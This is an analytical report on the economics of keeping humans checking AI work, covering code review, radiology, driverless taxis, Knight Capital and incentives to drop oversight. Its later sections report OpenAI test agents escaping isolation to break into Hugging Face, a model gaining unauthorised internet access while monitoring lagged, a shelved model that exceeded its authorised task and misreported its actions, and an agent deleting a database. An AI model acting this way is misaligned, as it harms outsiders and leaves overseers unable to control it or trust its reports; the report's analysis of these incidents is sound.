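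Some industries require a minimum amount of practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days. These are legal requirements, so they don't show that firms would maintain such skills voluntarily. Encouragement alone achieved less. The American aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator had no good way of knowing how often pilots did so.

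Gan and Gan want firms to measure skill rather than hours. A firm could plant known errors in otherwise correct work, switch off the automated checker, and count the errors people catch and their false alarms. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can distinguish a team that catches half the errors from one that catches 90%, but it is too small to detect a gradual loss of skill.

The prediction that better checkers weaken human skill depends on several conditions. Staff must contribute something useful while the checker works, not only when it fails. The limit on false alarms can't be very strict, unless the checker catches at least half of the errors without skilled staff. The firm must also notice when the checker has failed. A better checker need not weaken staff skill if it makes expert judgment more valuable, or if cheap training replaces the lost practice.

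### A company that doubled its code

Software is a good place to test these arguments, because developers record who reviewed what. They usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

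They roughly did. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total output of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. Review changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
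| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number she approved without comment about doubled. This looks like Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model, where a busy reviewer lets more doubtful work through. Reviewers don't seem to have placed special trust in AI, since AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. After the order to double output, AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

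He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality on two measures when the company cut back human review. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which they call "essentially flat". Reverts, or changes that undo earlier work, became a slightly smaller share of the total.

The measures can't show that human review was unnecessary. A high merge rate means little when reviewers have become more lenient. Developers revert a change when somebody notices a fault, so a security hole or a design that will be hard to maintain next year wouldn't appear in the figures. The steepest rise in AI-written code came after November 2025, which left only a few months for problems to surface. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no data to show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new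 ones, but they did find that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The flat revert rate has at least three possible explanations. Human reviewers may have caught few serious errors in the first place, the AI reviewers may have replaced them well enough, or the damage may not have appeared yet. The company also chose AI eagerly and spent freely on it, so other companies may get different results.

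Other studies of pull requests had mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in 224 organisations involved in AI, people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed them. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. The earlier rate was already below the usual 80%, so AI can't explain all of the difference. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents it studied received more comments than human ones,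 even though developers merged the agents' work faster.

None of these studies measured a catch rate. The company could measure its own by planting 100 known bugs in otherwise sound changes and recording which ones its human and AI reviewers each catch. If people caught nothing that the AI missed, the company lost very little by letting human review decline.

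## Radiology and driverless taxis compared

Radiologists still read nearly every scan in hospitals that have had capable AI for years, while taxis in several American cities carry passengers without a driver. In both industries, errors can kill, regulators oversee the work, and AI has beaten people on some measure of accuracy. Comparing them gives a rough idea of which factors keep a person in the job.

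### What the AI reads well

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A year later, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Yet Deena Mousa found in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) that the profession was thriving. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015.

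AI products have multiplied too. Mousa counted over 700 radiology models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) puts the number of authorisations at 1,094 by the end of 2025. But most models do a single task on one kind of image, such as detecting lung nodules on chest CTs. About 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans.

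A model's accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, according to Mousa. Hospitals use different equipment, and developers train their models on clear images with undisputed diagnoses. One radiologist told her about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Of the 2024 models with a reported number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar failure outside radiology. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

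A hospital therefore can't rely on the error rate p that a supplier measured somewhere else. It needs radiologists to read alongside the model until it has measured p on its own patients, so this reason for keeping them is temporary.

### X-rays that nobody reads

In Europe, some AI is already allowed to report scans without a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received its European safety certification in March 2022, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. It writes the reports for chest X-rays it classes as normal with high confidence and leaves the others to a radiologist.

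*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* tested ChestLink on 1,529 patients in the Copenhagen region. Specialists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and ChestLink flagged 1,090 of these (99.1%). The hospitals' ordinary reports identified 72.3% of them. This comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, since a radiologist may leave out a harmless finding unrelated to the patient's complaint. The gap was smaller for critical abnormalities, at 99.8% for ChestLink and 93.5% for the ordinary reports. But ChestLink cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays, about 120, or 8% of the total. A later Danish study, which RSNA (the Radiological Society of North America) reported, estimated that AI could clear more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than in current practice.

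In the largest of these tests, described in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran another company's AI on 63,083 X-rays at five hospital sites in Britain, without letting its results affect anyone's care. The AI classed 12,422 as normal, and experts found clinically significant abnormalities in 31 of those. They report a miss rate of 0.05%, but this is a share of all the X-rays, including those that radiologists would still read. The AI was wrong about one in 400 of the X-rays it would have cleared. The true rate may be higher, because the experts reviewed only cases where the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed, so they wouldn't have found anything that both had missed.

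The break-even rule can show whether a radiologist should still read the cleared X-rays. Suppose each reading costs £7 and she catches 70% of the AI's misses. Reading 400 X-rays then costs £2,800 and catches an average of 0.7 misses, so it is worth the money if the average miss does more than £4,000 of harm. A missed lung cancer does far more than that. But a hospital that pays for only one miss in 50 has a financial reason to keep her only if the average harm exceeds £200,000.

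Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands uses ChestLink but still has a physician validate its results. Oxipit, which supplies ChestLink and so may describe it favourably, says in its account of the project that the AI could report 15–20% of the hospital's chest X-rays on its own with 99.9% sensitivity. It says the hospital keeps the physician because Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act require one.

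The hospital would gain little by dropping this step. It takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and a doctor needs three to four minutes to read each one. Clearing 15–20% of them automatically would save between about 170 and 310 hours a year, at most two months of one doctor's time. A rival hospital that dropped the step would gain hardly any competitive advantage.

Breast screening offers larger savings, because programmes across Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, and about 97% of the images are normal. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining images. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the company's main study, of 461,818 women, tested a different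 way of using the AI.

Vara's system monitors each site and returns it to full human reading if the equipment or the AI's performance moves outside set limits. This fallback works only if the site still has enough practising radiologists to read everything. Vara says this monitoring provides the human oversight the AI Act will require. If so, the physician's role at Leiden may stem more from Dutch law than from the Act. Certification doesn't guarantee that screening programmes will adopt the system, because that will depend on each country's guidelines.

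American companies have mostly kept the radiologist. Natoe AI (2026) sells a service in which AI drafts a report and a radiologist reviews and signs it. Aidoc (2026) is developing a similar product for chest X-rays. The Swedish company Sectra (2026) bought Oxipit in April, but in November Sectra was still planning to seek FDA clearance for some of its applications.

Many radiologists don't want AI to read X-rays alone. In an informal RSNA poll after a debate in late 2025, 68.4% of respondents agreed that it wasn't yet good enough to do so for chest X-rays. They may be right, but many of them presumably have a stake in the answer. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Saurabh Jha, the radiologist on the other side of the debate, noted that pathologists don't recheck a machine's white blood cell counts. If AI proves as dependable at clearing normal X-rays,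 a second reading may come to seem as odd as rechecking those counts would.

### What keeps the radiologist reading

American regulation makes it harder to sell AI that works alone than AI that assists a doctor. According to Mousa, the maker of an assistive tool only has to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market, while the maker of an autonomous tool also has to show that it rejects images it can't handle. IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease caused by diabetes, is one of the few tools cleared to work alone. It may examine only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. A company that retrains its model needs new approval, so hospitals often use models older than the best available.

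Insurance adds a separate obstacle. Mousa reports that malpractice policies now often cover only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". This gives hospitals a direct incentive to keep a physician involved, unlike the absolute AI exclusions described earlier. She doesn't name an insurer using this wording, so it's hard to tell how common it is.

The insurer's refusal matters much less to a clinic if the software's maker accepts the liability itself. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, promises to reimburse clinics for damages from the software's errors if the clinics follow the conditions of its clearance. A maker will probably offer this only when it expects few errors, so insurance may delay autonomous reading more than prevent it.

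Payment rules can shape radiology even when they have little to do with errors. From 2001, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with computer assistance. By 2010, radiologists used it for about 74% of mammograms. But Mousa cites a study of 43 clinics in which the seven that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

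Billing rules could also keep a doctor involved after the AI no longer needs one. Mousa writes that hospitals wanting fully independent AI readings would have to push for exceptions to normal billing. If a hospital can charge $20 for a reading only when a doctor does it, paying her $15 to do it is worthwhile even if she never catches an error. The fee has the same effect in the break-even rule as a customer's willingness to pay more for human service.

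Radiologists also do work other than reading scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and much of the rest supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that the study counted meals and procedures that many radiologists never perform, so the share is probably higher for someone who mainly reads scans. Demand for scans also grows when reading them gets faster. After a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, and no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, use of imaging rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

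This explains why hospitals still employ radiologists, but not why a radiologist has to read any particular scan. High demand strengthens the case for letting AI clear the easy ones. Oxipit cites a Royal College of Radiologists figure that Britain has over 30% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. Every minute a radiologist spends on a normal X-ray delays someone else's result, which raises the review cost c.

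Of these forces, regulation has the clearest evidence. At Leiden, the AI was certified and had passed the hospital's own tests, but the hospital understood the law to require a physician. The case doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, though, because Leiden was still working out how to share responsibility and arrange insurance.

### How jurors judge a second reading

Liability can also affect how carefully a radiologist reads. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave 282 people a hypothetical malpractice case. In the case, AI correctly flagged the brain scan of a patient with stroke symptoms as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, so the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible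 brain damage.

One group read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while the other read that he had looked both before and after seeing it. The participants then decided whether he had met his duty of care. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after a double reading. If the number of readings made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 experiments.

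AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the result for double reading was close to the result for cases without AI. Participants seem to have blamed the radiologist for ignoring a correct warning, unless he had first formed his own view.

This gives radiologists an incentive to agree with the AI even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. A radiologist can protect herself by reading the scan first without the AI, but this takes longer. Suppose one scan in 10,000 leads to a $1 million claim. Reducing the chance of losing by 21.8 percentage points saves an average of about $22 per scan, so a hospital that pays these claims saves money if the extra reading takes less than $22 of her time.

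The experiment used one written case and online participants who didn't deliberate as a jury would. It also had no version in which AI read the scan alone, so it can't show whether jurors would punish a hospital more for having no radiologist. In the case used, the AI was right about the bleeding. If both the AI and the radiologist had missed it, a second reading might not have helped his defence, as AJMC notes.

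Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm from AI. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to be responsible, and another 41% wanted to share responsibility with the AI's maker.

### Did the safest taxi company win?

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their main example of a market that rewards safety. They compare four companies, describing Waymo as the most careful, Cruise and Tesla as aggressive, and Uber's self-driving unit as notoriously lax. They write that market success was "strongly correlated with safety", and they think safety caused the success.

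Uber fits the pattern. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone, and prosecutors charged her but not the company. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, though years of heavy losses and a pandemic that sharply reduced demand for its rides had also hurt the company.

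Cruise, which General Motors controlled, failed more suddenly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its vehicles' safety. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

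The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, so losing the permits mattered far more than the damages. For a business like this, the break-even rule also has to include the chance that an error makes the company lose its permit, multiplied by the permit's value. If one serious crash in ten ends a business worth $10 billion, each serious crash costs an average of $1 billion, not counting damages.

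Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation played a "small but helpful role", but also that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. These two statements are hard to reconcile. Passengers had little time to leave Cruise before the state stopped its service, and part of the state's complaint was about the company's honesty. Cruise's failure is good evidence that regulators can punish an unsafe company, but weak evidence that customers will.

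In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much Tesla's attitude to safety would harm the company. In June of that year, Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat. In January 2026, it began to offer some rides without one, despite federal investigations and lawsuits, including the one that led to the *Benavides* verdict.

Four companies are too few to show that safety caused success. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and its rich parent company was willing to wait many years for a profit. That funding may explain both why Waymo could be cautious and why it survived.

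### The careful company removed the driver too

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026, it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in several cities. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The researchers work for Waymo, and its cars drive only in areas it has chosen, but the choice of comparison alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

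Out of caution, Waymo kept test drivers at the wheel until it judged the system safe enough, and then it removed them. Its success therefore fits the third version of the reply, in which people stay only until the AI makes few enough mistakes, rather than the claim that companies do best by keeping people.

Liability didn't change the outcome. Waymo has no driver to share the blame for a crash, but it should employ one for that reason only if the driver would prevent more crashes than they cause. The Uber crash shows how poorly a bored person can supervise a car that usually drives itself.

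Waymo does use people, but only for some slower decisions. When a car meets something confusing, such as a blocked road, remote staff give it guidance while it continues to drive itself. Braking is fully automated.

Even that limited help can run short. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stalled cars blocked traffic. A company that sizes its remote team for an ordinary day will have too few people when one event leaves cars across the fleet needing help at once.

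### Where the two industries differ

| Term | Radiology | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | Low for clearing normal scans, but may rise at a new hospital | Well below human drivers', on Waymo's figures and in its areas |
| Harm (L) | A missed disease, which may take months to come to light | A crash, which people usually notice at once |
| Who pays (λ) | Mainly doctors, hospitals and their insurers, unless the maker agrees to | Mainly the company that runs the cars |
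| Cost of the human (c) | A few minutes of an expensive doctor's time | A driver's wage for the whole shift |
| Proving safety | Experts have to re-read scans or follow up patients, often at each new hospital | The company can count crashes per mile |

Human labor costs a similar amount per X-ray and per taxi ride, but hospitals and taxi companies can save that money in different ways. At $520,000 a year, an American radiologist costs about $250 an hour, so a reading of three and a half minutes costs about $15. A driver who earns $25 an hour and completes two rides an hour costs $12.50 a ride. The hospital can let AI report one X-ray in six and keep the radiologist for the rest. The taxi company saves nothing until the car needs no driver for the whole trip, and then it saves nearly all of the driver's wage. If one remote worker on the same wage can look after 40 cars, the labor cost falls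 to about 31 cents a ride.

Hospitals may save even less in practice. Radiologists at a Norwegian hospital group still had to sign off on examinations after the group introduced AI for finding fractures. The group had hoped to cut their reading time, but Antonopoulos reports little or no reduction.

Taxi companies can also prove safety more easily than hospitals can, at least for injuries. Deaths are harder because they are rare. The US has about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would cause fewer than one death in the 56.7 million miles that Waymo studied. A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than that average. For chest X-rays, a hospital first has to establish which patients were ill, and the Copenhagen study needed specialists to do this because ordinary reports weren't reliable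 enough.

Since the industries differ in every row of the table, two cases can't show which difference decided the outcome. Taxi companies might still employ drivers if a driverless car's errors came to light as slowly as a missed cancer. Hospitals might already let AI clear many scans if its makers accepted the liability, but only if the law didn't also require a physician. The people AI would replace also differ. Waymo's cars compete with ordinary drivers, some of them drunk or tired, while a hospital's AI competes with a specialist who has trained for years.

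European breast screening may soon help separate some of these causes. Vara's certification applies across the EU, but countries will decide at different times whether their guidelines allow programmes to use its AI. If programmes quickly stop having radiologists read clearly normal mammograms once the guidelines permit it, regulation was probably the main reason radiologists were still reading them. If they keep paying for those readings, fear of liability or doubts about the AI must matter more.

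## Whether an actor that removes its people loses by it

The break-even rule compares the cost of one check with the cost of the errors it prevents. An actor that removes its people takes a bigger gamble, gaining a steady advantage over rivals but accepting a small chance of disaster. Whether it loses by this depends mostly on how much of the disaster's cost it has to pay.

### A gamble that usually comes off

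Suppose a large bookkeeping company stops having people check its AI's payments and gains $10 million a year over its rivals. Each year there is a 5% chance of a failure that does $400 million of harm, nearly all of it to clients. If the company pays for all the harm, its expected loss is 5% of $400 million, or $20 million a year. That is twice what it gains, so on average it loses money by removing the checks.

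If the company has only $100 million, it is judgment-proof for the rest of the harm. Its expected loss falls to $5 million a year, and it gains an average of $5 million a year by removing its people. Its clients bear the other $300 million of each failure, an average of $15 million a year. With these figures, any company with less than $200 million to lose gains by removing its people.

Rivals will find it hard to learn from experience whether defecting pays. The chance of going ten years without a failure is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If 100 companies defect and pay the full cost of their failures, about 60 will be $100 million ahead after ten years. The other 40 will be about $400 million behind on average, since some fail more than once. Defecting costs the 100 companies an average of $100 million each, but a rival will see most of them doing well. After three years, about 86 of the 100 will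 have had no failure. A rival that watches ten defectors for three years has a 21% chance of seeing no failures.

Competition may then push the rivals to follow. Suppose there are only two companies, and a defector gains its $10 million by taking business from the other. If both defect, neither takes any business, but both run the risk. The table shows the average yearly result for each company in millions of dollars:

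| What a company pays after a failure | Both keep their people | Only one removes them | Both remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $400 million | 0 each | Defector −10, rival −10 | −20 each |
| At most $100 million | 0 each | Defector +5, rival −10 | −5 each |

When the companies pay in full, neither gains by removing its people, whatever the other does. When they pay at most $100 million, each does better by removing them. It earns 5 instead of 0 if its rival keeps people, and loses 5 instead of 10 if its rival doesn't. Both therefore remove their people and end up worse off than if both had kept them, and their clients bear the risk of two failures. In this example, making companies pay in full would stop the race without any rule about staff.

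### Future profits and a head start

A failure can also destroy profits that a company would have earned later. Victims can't collect those profits, but the owners still lose them. Suppose the company with $100 million expects future profits worth $150 million today. A failure that closes the business then costs its owners $250 million. Their expected loss is $12.5 million a year, so they are better off keeping people. General Motors lost far more from Cruise's suspended permits than from the damages after the crash.

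Future profits therefore give a healthy company more reason to be careful than damages alone can. A company close to collapse has few future profits to protect and so more reason to gamble. Success can also make a defector more careful. If the company with $100 million saves its $10 million a year for ten years without a failure, it will have $200 million to lose, and defecting will no longer be profitable. Its owners can avoid having more to lose by taking the money out each year.

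A head start can make removing people profitable even for a company that pays for all the harm it causes. Suppose such a company removes its bookkeepers for three years. It gains $30 million and expects to pay $60 million in damages. If it gets through those years without a failure, it also wins loyal customers worth another $50 million. It has an 86% chance of this, worth $43 million on average, so it comes out about $13 million ahead. It can then rehire its bookkeepers and keep the customers.

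With these figures, defecting is profitable if the head start is worth more than about $35 million, even for a company that bears the whole loss. A head start's value depends on how long it lasts, and the defector won't get much of one if customers can change bookkeepers in an afternoon.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a strong financial reason to be careful with its trading software, because it bore the losses from the software's mistaken trades. On 1 August 2012, faulty software cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The program followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data as modern AI does, but it sent orders to the market without human approval.

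The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated the failure. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an incomplete update. A technician copied new code to seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new system accidentally activated it. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and never retested the old program, so the program kept trading after customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

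People had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Nobody checked the technician's work. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the staff who received them generally didn't read messages of that type. Senior staff then saw unusual positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't show the limit or send alerts, and no automatic control enforced the limit. While the losses grew, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old program there too.

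Knight had humans on the loop, but they couldn't find the fault quickly enough. A person checking the update beforehand might have done much better, and the SEC concluded that a simple second check could have prevented the whole event. If such a check had cost $100 and caught 70% of mistakes like this one, it would have paid for itself even if only one update in 3 million led to a loss of this size. Checking rare changes to a system can be worth the money even when checking each of its decisions would be far too slow.

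Knight bore most of the harm and still didn't take this cheap precaution. It had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send wrong orders. Even a firm that pays for its own errors may badly underestimate how likely they are.

The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The fine was less than 3% of Knight's trading loss, so in this case the market penalty was far larger than the regulatory one. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors rescued the firm, which later merged with the trading company Getco.

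### Safeguards instead of people

Trading stayed automated after Knight's failure. Markets Media reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago soon proposed largely automatic remedies: limits on how many orders a firm can send in a given time, limits on its positions and losses, and a "kill switch" that stops trading. The SEC's settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including automatic limits that apply before an order reaches the market. The SEC was enforcing a rule it had adopted in 2010, which already required such controls.

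Automated trading has since remained dominant. Market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell shares, and high-frequency traders accounted for 45% of American share volume in 2025, according to Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined* (2025). Business Standard's *Trading with machine* (2025) reports that algorithms made about 54% of ordinary share trades by value on India's National Stock Exchange in early 2025, even though most traders in that part of the market are individuals.

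The benefits of algorithmic trading help explain why nobody abandoned it after Knight's loss. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that it had improved many measures of how well markets work in normal times, although some kinds may make unusual turmoil worse. A broker that responded to Knight's loss by having people approve every order would have traded more slowly than its rivals every day to avoid a rare loss. An automatic limit could have prevented most of that loss while adding almost no delay.

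Some exchanges still keep people for turbulent periods. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has human market makers who oversee trading alongside its automatic systems. During five very volatile days in April 2025, sharp price movements halted trading 25 times on the NYSE and 334 times on a competing exchange. PYMNTS's *NYSE Sees Record Message Volumes as AI Fuels Trading* reports that the NYSE credits its market makers with helping to keep prices stable. This may be partly true, but the NYSE is advertising its own service, and the two exchanges list different companies, which may explain some of the gap.

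Knight's main rivals also traded automatically, so Knight was not defecting by removing people from its decisions. Its case is better evidence of how an industry responds to a disaster. Knight's owners suffered badly, and the industry added limits and kept trading without human approval. Railway responded in much the same way after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, by putting a 48-hour delay on deletions.

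### What followed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to keep isolated, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This was a containment failure, so it isn't a plain case of a firm removing its staff. But the agents acted without anyone approving each step, and they harmed an outsider. The consequences for OpenAI give some idea of how much a very rich company loses by such a failure.

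OpenAI's first loss was time. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety work. The pause was short. OpenAI launched its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September and was training advanced models again by 20 September, when one of them gained limited access to the internet without permission.

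OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes into that second incident, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. People responding that slowly would have been far too late at Knight. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models again, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

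A bigger commercial setback came on 28 September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorized task and sometimes did not report its actions accurately. OpenAI gave these results as its reason, and they concern a different model from the one in the September incident. The breach had increased scrutiny of the company, which may have made it more cautious, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole cost of shelving the release to the breach.

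OpenAI still had plenty to sell after that setback. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that it had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and that a spokesperson said more models would follow soon. Training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tightened its security, blocked internet access and used teams of AI agents to test its defences. It had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, which had examined OpenAI's internal systems, reported further weaknesses on 22 October. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

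How much an 11-day pause hurts a company depends on how much of its lead the pause uses up. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about 6% of its lead, but might lose none if the rival paused too. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development across the industry. If companies agreed to slow down together, each would lose less ground by being cautious than it would by pausing alone, which gives rivals the full length of the pause to catch up.

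### California's lawsuit

The most important development since October is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November in a state court in San Francisco. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of trouble before the breach, despite having assured the public that it tested its models under constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has worked openly to understand and fix the problem.

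Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI companies, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users instead.

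No court has yet ruled on the claims, so the penalty could be anything from trivial to severe. An order restricting how OpenAI develops models could hurt it more than the fines, because it would slow the company down. Regulators may therefore have more influence over companies in a race through such orders than through fines.

The record so far only modestly supports the reply. OpenAI lost time, faced an investigation and a lawsuit, and had to spend more on safety. But it was training its most advanced models again within three months of the breach. Its published fixes were mostly stronger barriers and better monitoring, and none required a person to approve each action. A smaller company might not have survived the same events, so the penalty is probably smallest for the companies with the best chance of a large lead.

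### Who escapes the penalties

Damages, insurance and lost custom affect some actors far more than others. The entries below are rough judgments:

| Actor | Courts | Insurers | Customers | Damage to its own project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping service | Can make it pay, up to its assets | Can raise its premium | Can leave | Moderate |
| State using military AI | Rarely matter | Don't matter | Don't matter | Can lose it a battle |
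| Criminal group | Matter if police catch it | Don't matter | Hardly matter | Usually small per attempt |
| Firm using AI only internally, without insurance | Matter if someone traces the harm | Don't matter | Hardly matter | Can be severe |
| Actor expecting a decisive lead | May come too late | Matter little | Matter little | Can cost it the lead |

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument. The exclusion makes sense for a state at war, which pays no insurance premiums and seldom has to compensate foreigners harmed by its errors. If human approval takes a minute and an enemy's missile arrives in 40 seconds, a state that waits for approval may lose the whole engagement. A state can still order its forces to keep people in the loop, but it would do so for reasons of law, ethics or military control.

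Criminals may gain the most from full automation because most of their errors do them no harm. Suppose a fraudster has AI send 100,000 messages, and 99.9% of them fool no one, which doesn't hurt the fraudster. The other 100 bring in $500 each, or $50,000 in total. Paying a person 50 cents to check each message would use up all of that money. The threat of damages doesn't deter someone who already risks prison and hides from the victims, so the fraudster only has reason to avoid errors that help the police find them.

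Firms that use AI internally are harder to classify. A fund that trades its own money or a laboratory that has agents run its experiments has no customer who can object to a decision. If it is also uninsured, only the law and its own losses give it reason to keep people involved. The Hugging Face breach occurred during OpenAI's internal testing and harmed an outside company. Such harm to outsiders may become more common as firms find it in their own interest to leave more work unchecked.

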